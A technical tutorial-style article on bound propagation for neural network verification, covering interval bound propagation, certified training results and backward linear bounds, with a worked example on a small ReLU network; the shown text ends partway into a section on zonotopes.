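# Bound propagation for neural network verification and one-sided output bounds

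## The verification question and what a single bound can prove

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot prove this. Bound propagation, one of the main verification techniques, computes a lower bound that the network's output provably never falls below on the set, and an upper bound that it provably never exceeds. Many of the properties people want to prove need only one of these bounds.

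### The network, the input set and the property

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), and the next layer takes the result as its input. In a ReLU network, f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually has no ReLU. Since a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is linear on any region of inputs where no ReLU's input changes sign. Verification is easy when one such region covers the whole input set, but this is rare.

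A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output must have for every input in that set. Each instance in the field's yearly competition consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*). The 2026 edition used the standard file formats ONNX for the networks and VNNLIB for the conditions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

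One classification example is a network that labels images from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. It outputs ten scores, one per digit, and the label is the digit with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels one image as a 7. The input set is every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. This set is a box around the original image, with one dimension per pixel. The property is that the label stays 7 on the whole box. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call this local robustness in *Reluplex*.

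*Reluplex* tests its verifier, also called Reluplex, mainly on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The first property covers cases where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at most 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at least 1,145 feet per second. It requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1500, so an upper bound on that one output is enough to prove it if the bound is no greater than 1500.

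Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. The networks have been used as a benchmark ever since. MathWorks' 2026 documentation page *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is a worked example covering all of the competition's properties for them.

### Margins

The collision property compares one output with a fixed number, but classification compares outputs with each other, so bounding each score separately can fail to prove that the label stays the same. Suppose that on the box the score for 7 varies between 2 and 9 and the score for 1 varies between 1 and 8, but they rise and fall together, so that the score for 7 is always exactly 1 higher. The separate bounds only guarantee that the score for 7 is at least 2 and the score for 1 is at most 8, which isn't enough to prove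 that the label is always 7, even though it is.

The remedy is to bound the difference itself. A margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score. If z is the vector of values leaving the last hidden layer, the score of class i is wᵢ·z + bᵢ, and the margin of the correct class c over class j is

(w_c − wⱼ)·z + (b_c − bⱼ).

This is again a linear function of z, so one can replace the final layer with a linear layer whose rows are these differences. The network then outputs margins instead of scores, with nine margins for ten classes. If the original network ends in a softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, one can remove it first because it preserves the order of the scores. The classification is safe if every margin stays positive on the input set, so a positive lower bound on each margin proves the property, and no upper bounds are needed.

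When the lowest score determines the output, as in ACAS Xu, the order of subtraction is reversed. One ACAS Xu property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This gives four margins, each equal to another advisory's score minus the score for strong right.

A verifier can go further and fold the whole property into a single output, so that the sign of one minimum determines whether the property holds. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) does this for any logical combination of linear inequalities. For instance, an extra layer can compute the smaller of two margins a and b as b − ReLU(b − a). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, instead bounds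 each requirement separately when all of them must hold.

Requirements joined by "or" are harder to prove with a single bound. Another ACAS Xu property requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. At each input, some other advisory must score lower, but it need not be the same one throughout the set. If the score of clear of conflict minus that of one fixed alternative has a positive lower bound over the whole set, the property holds. Without such a bound, the property may still hold, because different alternatives may score lower on different parts of the set.

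An upper bound on f is a lower bound on −f with its sign changed, so upper bounds need no separate theory. The collision property, for example, requires that 1500 minus the score never be negative. The standard question, as Li and colleagues state it, is therefore whether f(x) > 0 for every x in a box.

### Reading the sign of a bound

Let m be the smallest value that f takes on the input set. The property holds exactly when m is positive. A bounding method computes a number L that is provably no larger than m, instead of m itself. If L is positive, m is too, so the property holds.

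A negative L proves neither that the property holds nor that it fails, and it is not even weak evidence of a violation. If L = −0.4, the true minimum may be −0.4, in which case some input violates the property, or it may be 2, in which case the property holds comfortably and the bound is loose.

A much simpler operation, running the network on one concrete input, gives an upper bound on the minimum m. De Palma and colleagues point out that any input in the set gives a valid bound, because m cannot be larger than a value that f takes on the set. If that value is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample and the property is false. Verifiers search for such inputs while also attempting a proof.

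An upper bound on the minimum is easy to confuse with an upper bound on the output, which is a number U that f never exceeds on the set. U limits the largest value of f, so if U = 10, the minimum could still be 3 or −3. U decides the question only if it is zero or negative, because then every input violates the property. For the standard question, a method needs only a lower bound and a few concrete inputs, so also computing U at the output is wasted effort.

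### Sound and complete

A method is sound if its bounds and proofs are never wrong, though the bounds may be loose. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but not complete. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* notes that incomplete verifiers are typically sound. Hence the verifier that Li and colleagues describe has three possible answers: verified, falsified and unknown.

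Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. A complete method is guaranteed to answer only if it has enough time, and the Reluplex procedure, which is complete, ran out of time on the four ACAS Xu networks. Complete and incomplete methods also overlap. De Palma and colleagues observe that many complete verifiers split the problem into smaller ones and run an incomplete bounding method on each, so a tighter bound helps both kinds of method.

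### Why exact answers are expensive

No efficient algorithm computes m exactly for ReLU networks in general unless P = NP, because deciding whether some input in the set violates the property is NP-complete. A violating input, once found, is quick to check, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also yield fast methods for every other problem in NP.

Katz and colleagues argued this by translating a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of the form "q1 or q2 or q3", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU then handles a clause:

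1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding up the results for n clauses gives an output that reaches n only if the assignment satisfies every clause. So the output can reach n if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

The original proof has a gap because a network's inputs are real numbers that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It tried to exclude values between these endpoints by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and a small ε, but the expression is 0 at x = 1/2, so that value passes. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs the translation. It also proves that whenever violating inputs exist, at least one is short enough to write down, which the other half of the original proof had not guaranteed.

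Their argument for that second part starts by guessing which side of zero each ReLU's input lies on. Fixing the sides makes the network linear and leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. All the difficulty is in the guessing, because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Simplifying the architecture in other ways does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks that are deep but only four neurons wide. Simplifying the input set does not remove the hardness either. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove hardness with one hidden layer and one output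 for every input set that contains an open region, however small. They state the result as coNP-hardness because they ask whether the property holds for all inputs, which is the complement of asking whether some input violates it.

Bound propagation gives up the exact minimum and accepts a number below it that is cheap to compute.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The same small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3], so the input set is a box around the point (0, 1). It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and no biases:

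- p1 = 2x1 + x2
- p2 = −3x1 + 4x2
- q1 = 4 ReLU(p1) − 2 ReLU(p2)
- q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2)
- output = −2 ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2)

The weights come from a numerical example in the appendix of Xu et al. (2020). At the centre of the box, p1 = 1 and p2 = 4, which gives q1 = −4, q2 = 6 and an output of 6.

The network has only four ReLUs, so its exact range can be computed by hand. Let a = ReLU(p1) and b = ReLU(p2). Both are nonnegative, so q2 = 2a + b is too, and applying the ReLU leaves it unchanged. ReLU(q1) is 4a − 2b when 2a exceeds b, and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore always the smaller of 2a + b and 5b − 6a, which leaves three cases to check.

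1. If p1 ≤ 0, then a = 0 and the output is just b, which lies between 0 and 18 on the box.
2. If p1 > 0 and p2 ≤ 0, then b = 0 and the output is −6p1 = −12x1 − 6x2, a negative number. The condition p2 ≤ 0 means x2 ≤ 0.75x1, so the output is at least −16.5x1, which is at least −33.
3. If both are positive, the output is the smaller of x1 + 6x2 and −27x1 + 14x2. The first expression is positive. In the second, x2 > 0.75x1, so it again exceeds −16.5x1 and hence −33. For the upper end, average the two expressions with weights 27/28 and 1/28. The x1 terms cancel and 44x2/7 is left. The smaller of two numbers cannot exceed their average, so the output is at most 44 · 3/7 = 132/7.

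The output therefore stays between −33 and 132/7, about 18.86, and it attains both values:

| Input (x1, x2) | p1 | p2 | q1 | q2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 11 | −2 · 22 + 11 = −33 |
| (6/7, 3) | 33/7 | 66/7 | 0 | 132/7 | −2 · 0 + 132/7 = 132/7 |

The property "the output is positive on the box" is false, and (2, 1.5) is a counterexample. The property "the output stays above −40" is true. A lower bound of −35 would prove it, but a lower bound of −45 would not, even though it is also sound. Later sections compute lower bounds at or below the exact minimum of −33 and upper bounds at or above the exact maximum of 132/7. The gap between a bound and the exact value measures how much precision the method loses by not going through the cases.

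## Interval propagation, where each lower bound needs upper bounds

Interval propagation, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), is the simplest way to bound a network's output. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer from the inputs. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are sound but often very loose.

### The rule for each layer

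Take an affine layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between the lower bounds l and the upper bounds u. The smallest possible value of a weighted sum comes from making every term as small as possible. A term with a positive weight is smallest at its input's lower bound, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at its input's upper bound. Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W, with zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ contain the negative ones. The rule, in the compact form that *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives, is

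- lower bound of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper bound of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so if the input lies between l and u, the output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same holds for any other increasing activation, such as tanh or the sigmoid.

The affine rule takes four matrix multiplications as written. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues use only two in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They describe each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new lower and upper bounds are the new centre minus and plus the new radius. The ReLU is easier to apply to endpoints, so the computation switches between the two forms, which takes little compute compared with the matrix multiplications.

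Interval propagation also needs little memory. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares it with CROWN, the backward method of the next section, in a widely used software library. CROWN needed substantially more memory, though authors choose it for its tighter bounds.

### The running network

In the example network, p1 = 2x1 + x2, with x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. Both weights are positive, so the lower bound is 2 · (−2) + (−1) = −5 and the upper bound is 2 · 2 + 3 = 7. For p2 = −3x1 + 4x2, the negative weight takes the opposite end of x1, which gives −3 · 2 + 4 · (−1) = −10 and −3 · (−2) + 4 · 3 = 18. After the ReLUs, a = ReLU(p1) lies in [0, 7] and b = ReLU(p2) in [0, 18]. The remaining layers work the same way:

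| Quantity | Interval bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | [−5, 7] | [−5, 7] |
| p2 | [−10, 18] | [−10, 18] |
| q1 = 4a − 2b | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| q2 = 2a + b | [0, 32] | [0, 20] |
| output = −2 ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2) | [−56, 32] | [−33, 132/7] |

The first layer's bounds are exact because each input occurs only once in each sum. The error starts in the second layer and grows from there. The lower bound of −56 is too loose to prove that the output stays above −40.

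### What asking for one side saves

Computing only the output's lower bound, −2 · 28 + 0, requires the upper bound of q1 and the lower bound of q2. The upper bound of q1, 4 · 7 − 2 · 0, uses the upper bound of a and the lower bound of b. The lower bound of q2, 2 · 0 + 0, uses the lower bounds of a and b. The calculation therefore uses six of the ten interval bounds in the table: one each for the output, q1, q2 and p2, and both for p1.

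We can skip four numbers out of ten here only because the network is so small. A first-layer neuron needs only one bound if all its paths to the output have the same sign, where the sign of a path is the product of the signs of its weights. Both paths from p2 are positive, so p2 needs one bound, but the paths from p1 have opposite signs, so p1 needs both. If a neuron feeds 100 neurons in the last hidden layer and the signs are random, the chance that all 100 paths have the same sign is 2⁻⁹⁹. Every neuron that feeds a neuron needing both bounds also needs both, so in a deep network practically every neuron before the last hidden layer does.

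A lower bound on a single output requires only one bound per neuron in the last hidden layer. But a classifier with ten classes has nine margins, and a neuron's weight is usually positive in some of them and negative in others, so most neurons need both bounds. The centre-and-radius form removes even the remaining saving, because the lower bound already requires both the centre and the radius, and computing the upper bound then takes only one more addition. In practice, a verifier that uses intervals can skip the upper bound at the output and hardly anything else.

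### Why the bounds are loose

The expression x − x is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval propagation gives it a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables with the same range. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) make this explicit when they define the method in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. When a network copies a value x into the pair (x, x), the interval rule replaces the interval B with the square B × B, although the true pairs lie only on its diagonal.

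The same thing happens in the running network, where the bound of −56 uses a = 7 in q1 and a = 0 in q2. If a must have the same value in both, but a and b may still vary independently over their intervals, the smallest output is −42, at a = 7 and b = 0. Using two values of a therefore accounts for 14 of the 23 units between −56 and the exact minimum of −33. The other 9 come from the first layer, where p1 and p2 have the same inputs. Since p1 reaches 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where p2 is 6, a = 7 and b = 0 cannot occur together.

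The need for both lower and upper bounds is thus closely related to the looseness of the result. If the calculation uses only one end of each input's interval, and no ReLU interferes, the bound is the network's value at a corner of the input box, so it is exact. Exact bounds for monotone networks rely on this property.

Merging the last layer with the property, so that the network outputs margins, removes one source of looseness. In the earlier example of two scores that always differ by 1, suppose the last layer computes them as z and z − 1 from a single neuron z in [2, 9]. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 2 − 8 = −6 on the margin. Subtracting the weights first gives (1 − 1)z + 1 = 1, so z cancels and the bound is exact. Earlier layers cannot be merged in the same way, because a ReLU separates the last layer from the one before it. Gowal and colleagues merged the last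 layer during training and got a small but consistent improvement, mainly in networks of limited capacity.

### A limit that no choice of weights removes

One might hope to rewrite any network so that interval propagation becomes exact on it. Consider the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On the interval from −r to r its exact minimum is 1 − r, so it stays positive for every r below 1. Interval propagation lets both ReLUs reach r at once and gives 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 1/2. A different network might do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that none can do well enough.

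The data set has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of any radius below 1 around them do not overlap. The output must have the right sign on all three intervals for every radius below 1, and the function f meets this requirement. The theorem is that there is no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or connections, for which interval propagation proves the requirement at every radius below 1.

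The output changes sign at −1 and 1, so by continuity it is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same value at two points, the range that interval propagation computes for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that value. Here the smaller interval lies within some radius less than 1 of the point 0. Its computed range contains 0, so the lower bound is not positive and interval propagation cannot prove that the output is positive there.

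*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, by Vechev, Mirman and Baader, proves that for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds as close as desired to the function's exact range. So if the radius is fixed in advance, at 0.99 for example, some network can be proved correct on the three points. However, no single network works for all radii up to 1.

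The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose the points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, interval propagation cannot prove any such network correct on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points when α = 1/2. A network with one hidden layer can still classify all of them robustly, but proving this requires another method.

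### Training a network to suit the bounds

These theorems still allow many networks on which interval propagation works well at one chosen radius. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, but Gowal and colleagues showed in 2019 that training directly on the interval bounds does.

Training uses two losses for each image. The first is the usual loss on the network's scores, and the second is the loss on the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The total is κ times the first loss plus (1 − κ) times the second. Training starts with κ = 1 and a perturbation radius ε of 0, then slowly lowers κ, typically to 1/2, and raises ε to its target. The method did not work well without the gradual increase in ε. A later technique, loss fusion, makes the loss itself part of the network.

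Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on tightness by counting the test images that a network misclassified or that they could not prove robust, first with interval bounds alone and then with a nearly exact solver that had ten minutes per image. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the two figures were close, at 8.21% and 8.05%. They were also close on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 68.44% and 67.96% with ε = 8/255. The difference was larger at ε = 2/255, with 55.88% against 49.98%. Training was fast. One pass over MNIST with a small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a rival method with tighter bounds.

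This training reduced accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of the unaltered test images, whereas an ordinarily trained one misclassified 16.66%.

### Why such training works, and why it costs accuracy

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain both effects with one ratio. They start with networks without activation functions, where the exact output radius can be calculated. For two layers with weights W1 and W2 and an input box of radius ε, the exact radius of the output is |W2W1|ε, while interval propagation gives |W2||W1|ε. Interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. For x − x, W1 copies x and W2 subtracts one copy from the other, so W2W1 is 0 but |W2||W1| is 2.

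Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the interval radius. It is 1 when the interval bounds are exact and near 0 when they are very loose. For two layers, it is 1 only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign. With random weights, tightness falls as one over the square root of the width, to about 0.056 at 500 neurons, and it falls exponentially with depth. For ReLU networks, they measure tightness on a vanishingly small box around an input, where no ReLU switches between active and inactive.

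Training on interval bounds pushes the weights towards agreeing signs. This tightens the bounds but reduces accuracy, because it rules out many of the functions that the network could otherwise compute. Mao and colleagues compared several methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label cannot change.

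| Training | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R (a weak penalty based on intervals) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals on a smaller box) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Plain interval training | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from earlier work, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the tightest network has the lowest certified accuracy. This is possible because the final check uses a complete verifier, which can prove properties that intervals cannot. A little tightness seems to be enough at this radius, and more lowers accuracy with no benefit. The pattern is different at ε = 8/255, where SABR and plain interval training certify 31.2% and 31.0%, and IBP-R only 27.9%.

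SABR centers its smaller box on an adversarial example, an input for which an attack has found a high loss. The training loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but verification is still sound because the proof is computed after training.

Tighter bounds do not make for better training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) repeats the usual explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. Training can adapt the weights to a crude bound, provided the loss changes smoothly, whereas a verifier has to work with fixed weights. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the resulting practice of using intervals for training and tighter bounds inside complete verifiers.

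### Results from 2026

The field's progress since 2019 depends on the radius. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned plain interval training and its successors with the same automated search. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a plain interval network reached 52.59% accuracy and 35.09% certified accuracy. A network trained with MTL-IBP, a newer method that mixes the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples, reached 54.18% and 35.27%. At ε = 2/255, the newer methods are well ahead. A SABR network reached 81.96% and 64.11%, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for a plain interval network.

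All these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They conclude that earlier papers overstated performance in the same way.

The other recent line of work trains a student network to imitate a teacher network that was trained only on adversarial examples. De Palma has the student match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. At ε = 2/255 this raised average accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, but at 8/255 certified accuracy hardly changed. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's output scores instead, and report certified accuracy up to 5.40 percentage points higher than matching hidden values gives in the same set-up. The teachers are almost impossible to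 verify. De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the student and 1.2% for its teacher.

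## Linear bounds computed backwards from the output

Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses the information that several neurons depend on the same inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. A bound on the output then becomes a linear function of earlier neurons, in which terms can cancel. In the running example, this raises the lower bound from −56 to −42 and reduces the upper bound from 32 to about 24.29.

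### Two lines around a ReLU

A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u outputs z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and one straight line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so bounding it linearly requires one line above and another below.

The upper line is the chord, which joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

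ReLU is convex, so between l and u its graph never rises above the chord. The chord touches the graph at both ends, so moving either end down would make the line unsound. For the lower line there is a choice:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

The line αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Setting α = 0 gives a horizontal line, and α = 1 gives z itself. Together with the chord, these two lower lines would enclose the graph in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced the verifier DeepPoly, which keeps only one lower line per neuron because keeping two could make the number of constraints explode as the analysis moves through the network.

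The worked example below uses α = 0 everywhere and takes the interval bounds as pre-activation bounds. The four ReLUs then have these lines:

| Neuron | l | u | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(p1) | −5 | 7 | 0 | (7/12)p1 + 35/12 |
| ReLU(p2) | −10 | 18 | 0 | (9/14)p2 + 45/7 |
| ReLU(q1) | −36 | 28 | 0 | (7/16)q1 + 63/4 |
| ReLU(q2) | 0 | 32 | q2 | q2 |

Since q2 is never negative, its ReLU is stable and both lines are q2 itself.

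### The backward pass for a lower bound

The backward pass starts at the output and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer. The coefficients are the output weights.
2. Replace each ReLU by its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the layer's weighted sums for the pre-activation values. This multiplies the row of coefficients by the weight matrix and adds any biases to the constant.
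4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input box.

Step 2 uses the same sign rule as interval propagation, but with lines instead of numbers, so −2 ReLU(q1) needs the upper line. Step 3 is exact, so all the looseness comes from step 2.

Let c be the row vector of coefficients on a layer's ReLUs, with positive part c⁺ and negative part c⁻. Let the diagonal matrices D and U contain the slopes of the lower and upper lines, and let the vector t contain the constants of the upper lines. In matrix form, steps 2 and 3 replace c with (c⁺D + c⁻U)W and add c⁻t and the contribution of the biases to the constant.

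On the running network, with a = ReLU(p1) and b = ReLU(p2) as before, the pass goes as follows:

- Output weights: output = −2 ReLU(q1) + 1 ReLU(q2)
- Lines for q1 and q2: output ≥ −2((7/16)q1 + 63/4) + q2 = −0.875q1 + q2 − 31.5
- Weights of the second layer: −0.875(4a − 2b) + (2a + b) − 31.5 = −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5
- Lines for p1 and p2: output ≥ −1.5((7/12)p1 + 35/12) + 2.75 · 0 − 31.5 = −0.875p1 − 35.875
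- Weights of the first layer: −0.875(2x1 + x2) − 35.875 = −1.75x1 − 0.875x2 − 35.875

Both input coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at the upper ends of the input ranges, x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. Its value is −3.5 − 2.625 − 35.875 = −42.

This improves on −56 but still falls just short of proving that the output stays above −40. The linear function is minimised at (2, 3), where the network's actual output is −12, well above −40. Two neurons account for the difference of 30 between the bound and the actual output. At (2, 3), b is 6 but the pass uses 0, and the coefficient 2.75 turns this into an error of 16.5. The chord for q1 is at 22.75 while q1 itself is 16, and the coefficient −2 doubles this error of 6.75 to give the other 13.5.

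Step 5 has a closed form for other input sets as well. Suppose the inputs lie within distance ε of a centre x₀, where an ℓp norm measures the distance. The minimum of a linear function with coefficients A and constant d is then

A·x₀ − ε‖A‖_q + d, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses this formula with DeepPoly. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality. For a box with equal sides, ‖A‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the example, the linear function equals −36.75 at the centre (0, 1), and subtracting 2 · (1.75 + 0.875) gives −42 again. For a disc of radius 2 around the same centre, the same coefficients give about −40.66. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues minimise a linear function over sentences in which an attacker may replace a limited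 number of words with synonyms, using dynamic programming word by word.

The same paper extends the pass from simple stacks of layers to any network without loops. If several later operations use a neuron's value, as with a skip connection, the algorithm processes all of them first. It then adds up their coefficients for that neuron before replacing the neuron with a line.

### The upper bound is a separate pass

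For an upper bound the choices in step 2 are reversed. A positive coefficient now calls for the upper line and a negative one for the lower line, and step 5 maximises instead of minimising:

- Output weights: output = −2 ReLU(q1) + 1 ReLU(q2)
- Lines for q1 and q2: output ≤ −2 · 0 + q2 = q2
- Weights of the second layer: q2 = 2a + b
- Lines for p1 and p2: output ≤ 2((7/12)p1 + 35/12) + (9/14)p2 + 45/7 = (7/6)p1 + (9/14)p2 + 515/42
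- Weights of the first layer: (17/42)x1 + (157/42)x2 + 515/42

The maximum is again at (2, 3), where the function equals (34 + 471 + 515)/42 = 170/7, or about 24.29. The exact maximum is about 18.86.

The final lower function has input coefficients −1.75 and −0.875, and the upper one has roughly 0.40 and 3.74. They diverge at the first replacement, where the lower bound uses the chord of q1 and the upper bound uses 0, so every later coefficient has to be computed separately for each bound. Anyone who needs only a lower bound can therefore skip the upper pass, whereas interval propagation allowed hardly any saving. Both passes use the same pre-activation bounds, which must be available before either starts.

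A program still needs only one routine, since it can find an upper bound on f by applying the lower pass to −f and negating the result. Starting from the weights 2 and −1 gives a lower bound of −170/7 on −f, so f is at most 170/7. The general algorithm of Xu and colleagues keeps two sets of coefficients at every node, one for each bound. The tutorial by Li and colleagues presents the algorithm with only the set for the lower bound.

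### Why going further back helps

There is something puzzling about this procedure, as Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, point out. Every replacement by a line makes the expression looser, and yet the final number is tighter. Their explanation is that the expression is looser, but the set of values over which one finally evaluates it is more exact. One can stop the pass at any stage and insert the interval bounds of the neurons reached so far. On the running network this gives:

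| Expression written in terms of | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(q1), ReLU(q2) | −56 | 32 |
| q1, q2 | −56 | 32 |
| a, b | −42 | 32 |
| p1, p2 | −42 | 32 |
| x1, x2 | −42 | 24.29 |

The lower bound improves when the pass goes through the second layer's weights. The terms −3.5a from q1 and 2a from q2 combine into −1.5a, so a no longer takes two values at once as it did in the interval bound. The upper bound improves only at the inputs, where (7/3)x1 from p1 and −(27/14)x1 from p2 nearly cancel.

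With α = 0 and interval pre-activation bounds, no backward step can loosen the bound, because both lines stay within the range that the interval rule gives the neuron. Other values of α may loosen it, because αz falls below zero when z is negative.

The resulting bound is also the best these lines allow. Minimising the output subject to one upper and one lower line per neuron is a linear program. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), the backward pass gives the same bound as a standard solver for this program under mild conditions, and far more efficiently. It can do so because the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which of its two lines matters.

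Lines that are tight for each neuron can combine into a function that is not tight for the network. In the example, the final lower function stays at least 7.69 below the true output everywhere on the box. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. Raising the function by 7.69 would be sound and would improve the lower bound from −42 to about −34.3. However, computing the size of the gap is itself a hard problem.

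### Forward propagation and zonotopes

One can also propagate linear functions from the inputs towards the output. In this forward mode, each neuron has a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs, computed from the functions of the previous layer. In the running network, the lower function of a is 0 and the upper function is (7/6)x1 + (7/12)x2 + 35/12.

The forward mode gives the same upper bound of 24.29, but its lower bound is −56, no better than intervals. The upper function of q1 is four times the upper function of a, while the lower function of q2 is 0. When the output combines the two, a has already been replaced by two different functions, so its terms can no longer cancel to leave −1.5a. The backward pass combines all the uses of a before choosing a line.

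Forward propagation also makes it harder to compute only one side of the output bounds. The output's lower function depends on the upper function of q1, which in turn depends on the upper function of a and the lower function of b. The method therefore has to propagate both sides through the hidden layers, as in interval propagation. Forward propagation is mainly attractive for networks with few inputs and many outputs, because it stores one coefficient per input for every neuron.

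A zonotope keeps the two sides together in a different way. It gives each neuron a single linear expression with extra symbols for the uncertainty. With λ = u/(u − l), an unstable ReLU becomes

ReLU(z) = λz − (λl/2)(1 + e), where e lies between −1 and 1.

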